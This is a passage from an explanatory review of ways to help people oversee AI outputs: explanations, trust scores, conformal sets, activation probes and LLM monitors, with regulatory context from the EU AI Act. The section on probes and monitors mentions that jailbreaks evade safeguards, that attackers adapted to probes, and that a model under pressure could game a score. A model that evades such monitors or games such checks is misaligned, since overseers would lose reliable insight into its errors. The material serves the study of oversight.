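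The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. Solving a large maze takes a lot of work, but anyone can recognise a valid path. A hard biography is short but ambiguous, since the same words might describe a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting them doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Explanations seem to help most when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Where recognising it takes the same knowledge as finding it, they mainly help people who could have answered without the AI. Even on the easy biographies, people who saw a wrong AI answer with highlights chose that answer more often than people who had no AI.

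### Evidence and written reasons

If the benefit comes from checking, source documents should help people more than a description of the AI's reasoning. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied both in a fact-checking task in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims each, such as the claim that a wind turbine never produces as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

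One group saw the model's verdict and level of certainty with no explanation. Another saw written reasons for the verdict, and a third saw written reasons for the level of certainty. All three groups could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. In the last column, a decision is right if the person used a right verdict or declined to use a wrong one.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened every document | Right decisions |
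|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% | 68.7% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% | 68.3% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% | 69.6% |

People used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Those given written reasons were less likely to open every document, but their decisions were about as good. The reasons seem to have served as a summary of the documents, which people could still open when the summary looked doubtful. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

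Written reasons did better here than in most of the earlier experiments, since they did not significantly increase over-reliance. The evidence is the likely cause, but the experiment can't confirm this because everyone had access to the documents. A direct test needs people who see the evidence without the AI's verdict or reasons, as in one of Jain and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind.

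How easily people can reach the evidence probably matters too. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an early trial without a time limit, people focused so much on the documents that they largely ignored the AI. Evidence can also persuade people without proving anything. The documents did not name their sources, yet some participants put more trust in documents just because they contained statistics.

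### Examples that reveal a mismatch

Similar past cases can also make checking easier, if someone chooses them to help reveal errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) had 98 English speakers judge whether an AI had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misidentified, and every digit came with three examples of the number the AI had chosen.

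The usual method picks the examples that the model represents as most similar to the image. If the AI mistakes a badly written 4 for a 7, this method picks the 7s that look most like that 4, which are likely to be odd 7s that make the mistake seem reasonable. Ford and Keane's method instead picks typical 7s, which make the 4 look out of place. It finds them by comparing candidates with an average 7 in the parts of the image that matter most for recognising a 7.

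People who saw the typical examples judged 70% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw the usual ones, a difference of nearly two digits out of 36. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They did better because they rated the AI's errors as less likely to be correct, while their ratings of its right answers barely changed. But they did not find the examples more helpful or trust the AI any differently.

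Every participant saw either typical examples or the usual ones, so the experiment shows that typical examples work better than the usual ones but doesn't show whether they work better than none. Clean images of single digits are also much simpler than medical scans, where it may be hard to say what a typical case looks like.

Explanations can also expose errors by showing similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 26 people who thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. People accepted fewer wrong predictions when they saw these examples than when they saw feature weights, and with the examples, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Seeing that the AI had failed on a similar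 case gave people a reason to doubt it on the current one. The study was small, and about three-quarters of the participants were regular or expert users of machine-learning tools.

### Finding a fault that affects many cases

So far, explanations have been judged by whether they improve individual decisions. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations may be better suited to other tasks, such as debugging or auditing a model. Someone who finds a recurring fault can correct it for every future case, but an experiment that only counts correct individual decisions doesn't measure that benefit.

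*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

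Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than the others. Hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it. The researchers considered it too risky to use because it might also contain other dangerous patterns they couldn't see.

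An outside score built from the same records would have missed this fault. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 11% of the others. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death is perfectly calibrated. If the overseer looks up 20 similar past patients and finds that 19 survived, that agrees with the prediction. The score would rate the output as reliable, and this would be correct for the outcomes in the records. But those records show what happens to asthma patients who get intensive care, and the hospital wants to know what would happen without it.

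A reader could catch the error because she could compare the reason given in the rule with medical knowledge from outside the data. She might have missed a less familiar pattern, so readable rules don't guarantee that errors will be found. Scores can also help a developer locate faults when low scores cluster in one group of patients, but they don't show what the model has learned about that group.

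To find a fault in the model, an auditor also needs a different kind of explanation, one that describes what the model actually does. An explanation used to check a single answer doesn't have to describe how the model found it. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards. A reasoning trace that doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer, the problem Palod and colleagues warn about, could still help someone check a proof while hiding the fault an auditor is looking for.

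### Learning the task

Explanations may also teach people to make better decisions themselves. Fok and Weld argue that if an AI is better than people at a task and its explanations describe patterns that people can recognise, people can apply those patterns to later cases. A radiologist who sees a score of 60% knows to be careful with that scan, but doesn't learn what to look for on the next one.

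There is some evidence that explanations help people learn the task. The people in Chen and colleagues' study used the similar examples to form new ideas about which features mattered. Berger and colleagues found that feedback was associated with better performance only where people had explanations. But neither study tested whether people later made better decisions without the AI, which would show that they had learned the task.

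### Contesting a decision

The person affected by a decision may need an explanation even if the overseer doesn't. Suppose the school refuses a student a place on a course because the AI predicted a mark of 46. There is little she can dispute if the school tells her only that the prediction is 85% reliable. But if she learns that ten absences lowered the prediction by five points, she can show that she spent five of those days in hospital.

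This argument rests on the idea that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, so it holds even if explanations do not make decisions more accurate on average. To support a challenge, an explanation must be truthful about what influenced the decision, since a persuasive but inaccurate one would lead the student to dispute the wrong point or give up a good objection.

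Article 86 of the EU AI Act makes part of this idea a legal right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not require feature weights or a reasoning trace, but a reliability score alone could hardly satisfy it, because a score contains none of the reasons for the decision.

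Article 14 of the same law requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to interpret outputs correctly, override them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much. None of these requirements calls for an explanation with every output. An outside score that identifies doubtful outputs could help an organisation comply, and a persuasive explanation that increases over-reliance could work against the article's purpose.

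The two articles have different start dates. An amendment passed in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as education, hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

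The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from the Act's general start date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the amendment delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right before December 2027.

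## How do neighbour agreement and conformal sets score a single answer?

Scoring an AI's answer from outside requires information about the AI's mistakes that doesn't come from the AI. Two well-known methods get it from past cases with known right answers. Neighbour agreement finds the past cases most similar to the new one and checks whether their known answers match the AI's. Conformal prediction uses past cases to build a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Neither method requires retraining the model.

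### The trust score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) argues that the confidence reported by a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, may not be the best guide to whether its answer is right. The paper's trust score compares the classifier with a much simpler method. That method treats cases as points in a space where similar cases lie close together, and gives each new case the label of the nearest known case.

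1. Group the training examples by their right answer, for example scans with a lesion and normal scans. Within each group, find the examples that lie far from their neighbours and drop a chosen share of them as outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of the class the AI predicted.
3. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
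4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose the AI labels a scan as showing a lesion. The nearest known lesion is 2 units away and the nearest normal scan is 6 units away, so the trust score is 6/2 = 3. The AI gives another scan the same label, but the nearest known lesion is 5 units away and the nearest normal scan is only 4, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A score below 1 means that the case is closer to a different class than to the one the AI chose, so the simple method would have given a different answer.

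Dropping outliers matters because one bad example can reverse the result. If a normal scan mislabelled "lesion" lay 1 unit from the second scan, the score would be 4/1 = 4 instead of 0.8.

The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't directly give the probability that the AI is right. To learn how often it is right when the score is 3, someone has to check past cases with scores near 3. The ratio also doesn't show how unfamiliar a case is. A scan 20 units from the nearest lesion and 60 from the nearest normal scan also scores 3, although it resembles nothing in the training data.

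Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes when identical-looking cases have different right answers. For example, if 30% of the scans that look like this one are normal, "lesion" is the best available answer and may get a high trust score even though it is wrong for that 30%.

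### Comparisons with the model's own confidence

Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five standard datasets with fairly few features, using three kinds of classifier. It was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying right and wrong answers. When they trained a network for longer to make it more accurate, the trust score still did better, but by a smaller margin.

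A disagreement between the simple method and the AI should become a somewhat less useful warning as the AI improves, because the simple method makes many mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, the simple method is right 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it is wrong in 37% of the cases where the two disagree. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it is wrong in only 11% of them, so about eight out of nine warnings are false alarms.

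The trust score did worse on images. It gave little or no improvement over confidence on three standard image datasets. Jiang and colleagues describe their finding on a fourth, which has 100 classes of photographs, as "essentially a negative result".

Images are difficult partly because a computer represents them with so many numbers. The distance between two random points in a square typically varies by about half its average. With 1,000 independent features instead of two, it varies by only about 2%, so the ratio of two distances is nearly always close to 1. The effect is weaker in real images because their features are far from independent. Jiang and colleagues also measured distances between the network's internal representations of the images, sometimes after reducing these to 20 numbers, but this didn't solve the problem.

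Later comparisons were also unfavourable to the trust score and its competitors. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine ways of scoring a prediction on six sets of medical images. None consistently beat the simplest, the probability the network assigns to its own answer. The trust score did well on four of the sets but significantly worse on the other two, images of kidney cells and chest X-rays. On those two, the network's internal representations did not separate the classes as well, so the nearest example was a less reliable guide to the right answer. On most of the sets, an overseer who used the network's own probability and was willing to have one in five right answers flagged would still have missed many of the errors.

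*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared a wider range of methods and causes of failure and found that plain confidence performed best overall. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also concludes that elaborate scores rarely do better than plain confidence, and adds that scores based on distance are aimed more at unfamiliar inputs than at wrong answers. For a model that reads chest X-rays, a photograph of a teapot is an unfamiliar input, but many errors occur on ordinary X-rays that fall near the border between two diagnoses.

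### Choosing a distance

A neighbour score depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a student studies three hours a week and has missed ten days, and the school's model predicts that the student will fail. The nearest past student who failed also studied three hours and missed 14 days, a distance of 4. The nearest who passed studied nine hours and missed ten days, a distance of 6. The trust score is 6/4 = 1.5, which supports the prediction.

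Suppose the school counts missed lessons instead of days, with five lessons a day. If the same two past students are still the nearest, the one who failed is now 20 units away, and the trust score drops to 6/20 = 0.3. The score now counts against the prediction, even though the students are the same.

Putting all features on a common scale removes the problem of units, but someone still has to decide how much each feature should matter. For images and text, this depends on an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs get similar embeddings.

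Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several encoders in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*. They scored the answers of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". For each class, they averaged the embeddings of 16 labelled images to get a typical example. They then measured how similar each new image was to the typical example of the class CLIP chose.

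With the best encoder, DINOv2, this similarity had an average AUROC of 0.77 across ten datasets, which is worse than the 0.82 for CLIP's own confidence. The sum of the two reached 0.87. The gain varied with the encoder and the type of image:

| Images | CLIP's confidence alone | With CLIP's own image encoder | With MoCo v2 | With DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
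| Satellite photographs | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Car models | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average of ten datasets | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

DINOv2 helped a great deal with flowers but hardly at all with cars, where CLIP's own encoder did better. An organisation using such a score would therefore have to test encoders on its own cases.

The labelled images may have helped because they were new information. CLIP had not been trained on these datasets, whereas Jiang and colleagues' networks had already trained on the examples the trust score used. The labelled images can also mislead. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird, so a water bird photographed on land may look like a land bird. Their method still beat CLIP's confidence, but by a smaller margin.

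### Neighbours in the embeddings of language models

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) applied the same idea to text in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*. They adjusted a language model's confidence using the 32 nearest training examples. Confidence stays high only if those examples are close and most of them have the label the model predicted. Unlike the trust score, this method would therefore treat a case far from all the training examples as doubtful.

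On film reviews that the model classified as positive or negative, the neighbour-based adjustment greatly improved calibration, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.4 percentage points to 0.95. Discrimination barely changed, with AUROC rising from 0.984 to 0.986, though there was little room for improvement on such an easy task.

A chatbot that answers open questions has no fixed classes to compare. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) instead looked up the 20 questions most similar to the new question, from a set with known answers that the model had already attempted. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the new answer was right. The classifier used the model's stated confidence, whether the model had answered each of the 20 questions correctly, and how similar each was to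 the new question.

Mbacke and colleagues tested this on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions. Compared with stated confidence alone, AUROC changed by between −0.001 and +0.035, with an average gain of about 0.015. The largest gain was on hard factual questions, where the AUROC for the full-size GPT-4.1 rose from 0.632 to 0.667. When they also asked the model each question 21 times and added measures of how much the answers varied to the classifier's inputs, the AUROC reached 0.782. But the best of those measures, which is not an outside score, reached 0.769 by itself.

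Calibration improved much more, but most of that gain didn't require neighbours. On questions people had typed into Google, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was off by 32 percentage points on average. The classifier with neighbours cut this to 2.5 points, and just rescaling the stated confidence cut it to 1.6.

The gains in AUROC may be small because similar questions are not always equally hard for the model. A question about a famous physicist's birth year is very similar to one about an obscure physicist's, but the model may answer only the first correctly. Looking up neighbours should work better when mistakes cluster by topic, for instance if a model is weak at tax law in general. It also requires a large set of marked questions, because in a small set even the nearest questions may not be similar.

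### How to build a conformal set

A conformal set contains one answer when the model strongly favours it and usually more when several answers are plausible. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside *n* calibration cases with known right answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
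3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold, *q*.
4. For a new case, include every possible answer *y* whose score is no higher than the threshold, which means 1 − *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, and the error rate is 20%. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. The set includes an answer if its score is at most 0.60, which means the model gave it a probability of at least 0.40.

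| Probabilities of answers A, B and C | Scores | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.85, 0.90 | A |
| 0.45, 0.42, 0.13 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.87 | A and B |
| 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.62, 0.65, 0.73 | empty |

The set in the last row is empty because the model is so uncertain that no answer reaches 0.40, though one of the three may well be right. An overseer should treat an empty set as a strong reason to review the case. Other scoring methods add up the probabilities from the most likely answer downwards, so the size of the set reflects the difficulty of the case more closely.

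The method works because the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places when sorted with the nine calibration scores, provided all ten cases come from the same source. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. When it is, it is no higher than the eighth calibration score, so the right answer is in the set. This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate or that its probabilities are calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

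The number of calibration cases limits how low the error rate can be. With nine cases and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 10, but there is no tenth calibration score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every answer. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 calibration cases.

### Average coverage and the case in hand

The 80% is an average over many cases, and an overseer looking at one set can easily misread it. Suppose that out of 100 sets, 60 contain one answer and 40 contain two. The right answer might be in 42 of the one-answer sets and 38 of the two-answer sets, for a total of 80. The 80% guarantee still holds, but an overseer who accepts every one-answer set will be right only 70% of the time.

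The average is also taken over different possible calibration sets, while a real user has just one. With nine calibration cases, that user's long-run coverage is typically around 12 percentage points above or below 80%, and with 999 the gap is typically a little over one point.

Coverage for rare classes can be far below the average. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, built conformal sets for photographs of 1,081 plant species, some far more common than others. With a target coverage of 90%, the sets contained only 1.57 species on average, but for 421 of the species, they included the right answer less than half the time. High coverage of the common species kept the average up, and most of the threatened species in the data are rare.

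One remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each species, so that the 90% applies to each one. A species with fewer than nine calibration photographs gets an infinite threshold and therefore appears in every set. With this method, the average set contained 780 species, too many to help someone identify a plant.

Ding and colleagues found better compromises. One of their methods divides the model's probability for each species by how common that species is, so rare species enter the set more easily. The sets grew to only 2.57 species on average, and the number of species with coverage below 50% fell from 421 to 180.

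With enough data, conformal methods can guarantee coverage separately for large groups, such as men and women. But Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. They note that some applied papers still describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A radiologist makes the same mistake by reading "80%" as the chance that this patient's diagnosis is in this set.

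### What happens when the cases change

The rank argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If someone shuffled them together, the scores would not help identify the new one.

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the model now gives the right answer a probability 0.2 lower on every case. Nine cases like those in the calibration set would score 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 1.00. Only six fall within the old threshold of 0.60, down from eight. The software would still label its sets "80%", and nobody would notice the drop until the right diagnoses were known.

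An overseer can also break exchangeability by choosing when to look at a set. If she consults sets only for scans she finds difficult, those scans are not typical of the calibration cases, and the sets may contain the right answer much less often than 80% of the time. The same can happen if the hospital sends only unusual patients to the AI.

Statisticians have developed corrections for such changes. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new cases, which requires knowing how they differ. Another keeps adjusting the threshold as right answers become known, loosening it after misses. Both need information that an overseer may not have in time.

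However, the calibration cases don't have to resemble the model's training data. A hospital can take a model trained in another country and calibrate it on a few hundred of its own patients. The guarantee then applies to future patients like those, even if the model is less accurate on them than on patients from the country where it was trained.

### Why a set does not settle the decision

When a conformal set contains more than one answer, the overseer still has to choose among them, even if the set has perfect coverage. Hullman and colleagues argue that a conformal set is harder to act on than a calibrated probability because it doesn't show which of its answers are more likely.

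Suppose a doctor uses a low error rate that makes the threshold 0.95, so that a set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 5%. Two patients both get the set {harmless mole, melanoma}. For the first, the probability of melanoma is 6%, and for the second it is 50%. An unnecessary biopsy has a cost of 1 and a missed melanoma a cost of 10. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected costs are:

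| Probability of melanoma | Biopsy | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.50 × 10 = 5.00 |

The first patient should not have a biopsy and the second should. A doctor who sees only the sets can't tell these patients apart.

She could fill the gap with her own knowledge of how common each disease is. Hullman and colleagues work through a case with three possible states, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth. Someone who sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage might split the 95% in proportion to how common B and C are, which gives 63% for B, 32% for C and the remaining 5% for A. This treats the average coverage as if it applied to this particular set.

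The set is enough for a decision maker who wants to guard against bad outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues proved in 2025 that such a person, knowing only the set, should choose the action whose worst result across the answers in the set is least bad. In the example, the worst result has a loss of 1 with a biopsy and 10 without one, so the doctor would order a biopsy for both patients. That may be reasonable in cancer care, but it would lead to many unnecessary biopsies if most of her patients were like the first.

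Hullman and colleagues do not conclude that people should avoid conformal sets. A calibrated probability determines the best decision only if the overseer has no relevant information beyond what the model was given. If a patient mentions that her mole has been changing for months and the model was given only a photograph, 6% is no longer the right probability for the doctor to use. People may also consider more possibilities when they see a list than when they see one answer with a percentage, but whether this improves their decisions is an empirical question.

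Like an explanation, a set is most useful to an overseer who can recognise the right answer but would not have thought of it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a plant lover who cannot name a plant but can compare it with photographs of a few candidates. They simulated two extreme users. One always picks the right answer if it is in the set, and the other picks from it at random. With sets of three answers and 90% coverage, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second 30%.

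### How much of a conformal set comes from outside

In the usual version of conformal prediction, the scores come from the model's own probabilities. The calibration cases contribute a single number, the threshold. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer, the set will contain only that answer, just as it would if the answer were right.

Conformal prediction therefore resembles the relabelling of Score B in the first section. It turns the model's probabilities into sets with a known average error rate, but it adds nothing that helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because anyone with the probabilities and the threshold could work out every set. Bernhardt and colleagues likewise found in their benchmark of medical images that methods known for better calibration did not reliably detect more errors.

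Chatbots raise a further problem because they have no fixed list of possible answers. Researchers have adapted the method by having the model generate several responses and building a set from those. Mbacke and colleagues point out that this still requires a score for each response, so the result depends on how good those scores are.

The guarantee holds for any way of scoring, so a developer could use distances to known cases instead of the model's probabilities. The score for each possible answer could be the reciprocal of the trust score, which is the distance to the nearest example with that answer divided by the distance to the nearest example with a different one. For the two lesion predictions at the start of this section, that gives 2/6 = 0.33 and 5/4 = 1.25. Both the ranking of the answers and the threshold would then come from labelled cases. If the distances were a poor guide,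 the sets would keep their average coverage but contain more answers.

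## How do probes and monitors score a language model's output, and do they beat its own confidence?

Neighbour scores and conformal sets are easiest to build when the possible answers form a fixed list, but a language model writes free text. Asked where Einstein was born, it may write "Ulm" or "He was born in Ulm", which are the same answer in different words. A longer reply may make nineteen correct statements and one false one. To score such outputs, developers can use the model's own confidence, train a probe on its activations, or have a monitor read the text.

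### The model's own confidence in free text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This product is tiny for long texts, even when each token was likely. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Researchers therefore usually correct for length, for instance by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 here.

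This internal probability depends partly on wording. If the model splits its probability between starting with "Ulm" and starting with "He was born", each text gets a lower probability, even though both lead to the same answer.

Stated certainty is the figure a model writes, such as "95%", when a user asks how sure it is. The model produces this figure the way it produces any other text, so it need not match the internal probabilities. For example, a model can write "95%" after an answer whose key word had a probability of only 0.4.

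A third measure comes from asking the same question several times. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, describe a version called semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose seven of ten samples name Ulm, two name Munich and one names Stuttgart, all in differently worded sentences. The entropy is

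−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples named the same town and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences would count as complete disagreement even if they all named the same town.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers can be a much better guide to correctness than its stated certainty, as it was in Mbacke and colleagues' test on hard factual questions. But ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten.

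### How a probe works

A probe uses the model's activations instead of its words. To build one that predicts whether an answer is right, a developer can follow these steps:

1. Give the model a large set of questions with known answers and mark each of its outputs right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at one layer for each output, for example at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, **h**, often several thousand long.
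3. Fit a weight for each number and a constant *b*, so that the formula *p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*) gives high values for right outputs and low values for wrong ones. Here **w** · **h** is the weighted sum, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Choose a threshold using outputs that played no part in the fitting, and send new outputs that score below it to review.

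Suppose the layer had only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5. If the fitted weights were 0.6, 0.4 and −1 and the constant was 0.3, the sum would be 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, this output would go to review.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula and reports that more complicated probes did no better. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler method in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the model's activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages. About 160 graded questions were enough for a reasonable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and performance levelled off around the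 middle of the network.

Their probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A developer could therefore use such a score to send the question to a person or search for documents first.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. A hospital that runs its own model can build one, but a hospital that uses a chatbot through a company's website depends on the company to supply the score.

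### Monitors that read the transcript

A monitor can be a second language model that reads the user's request, the reply and sometimes the reasoning trace. It needs no access to the first model's activations, and a developer can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got a score from such a monitor by giving it two verdicts, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them. If the high-stakes verdict gets 0.03 and the low-stakes verdict gets 0.01, the score is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. The team also built monitors by training a language model directly on labelled examples.

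Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a monitor read everything could double the cost of running the system if the monitor is as capable as the model it watches. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the model has already computed.

### Cheap probes as a first filter

McKenzie and colleagues compared the two approaches at spotting conversations where a bad answer could do serious harm. They trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, then tested the probes on quite different material, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

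McKenzie and colleagues' best probe design had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets they used to choose among designs. On the test data, probes did about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger monitors did better. With false alarms limited to 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best monitor caught 55%.

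They conclude that probes would work best as a first filter. In their system, the probe scores every conversation, and a larger monitor also reads those with scores near the middle. With the same amount of computation, this combination did better than the probe or the monitor alone. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also helped noticeably.

GPT-4o supplied the labels, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the cases it rated as ambiguous, so real traffic is likely to be harder. Their flag also means only that an error would do serious harm, not that the model has made one. A question about the dose of a dangerous drug is high-stakes even when the model answers it correctly.

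Probes can fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One likely reason is that many probes average their scores over all the tokens. Suppose ten tokens that describe an attack score 5 each and all the others score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.005 in one of 10,000.

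One of Kramár and colleagues' new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text around an attack no longer dilutes the signal. This improved results on long prompts without training on them, which would have taken more than ten times the resources. Performing well across different conditions also required varied training examples, and they say they have not fully solved the problem for multi-turn conversations or for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

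As in McKenzie and colleagues' study, combining the two methods worked best. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. The new methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. Any such score can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure when a model or a user is under pressure to pass it.

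### Probes against internal probabilities

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, which neither of the previous two studies did. It used 500 trivia questions and seven fairly small models, and compared probes with the models' internal probabilities, corrected for length. The table shows the AUROC of each.

| Model | Parameters | Probe | Internal probability |
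|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Internal probability did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Roy and colleagues report six such models and a largest gap of 0.157, but their figures for the individual models show five, with a largest gap of 0.101. The test used 500 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the gaps for the two largest models probably aren't.

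The comparison favoured the probe by using its best result from five positions in the text. But Roy and colleagues trained it on only about 400 questions at a time, which put it at a disadvantage. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes kept improving up to about 2,560 questions. They also found the clearest signal in the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, so results from small models may underestimate what probes can do in today's leading models.

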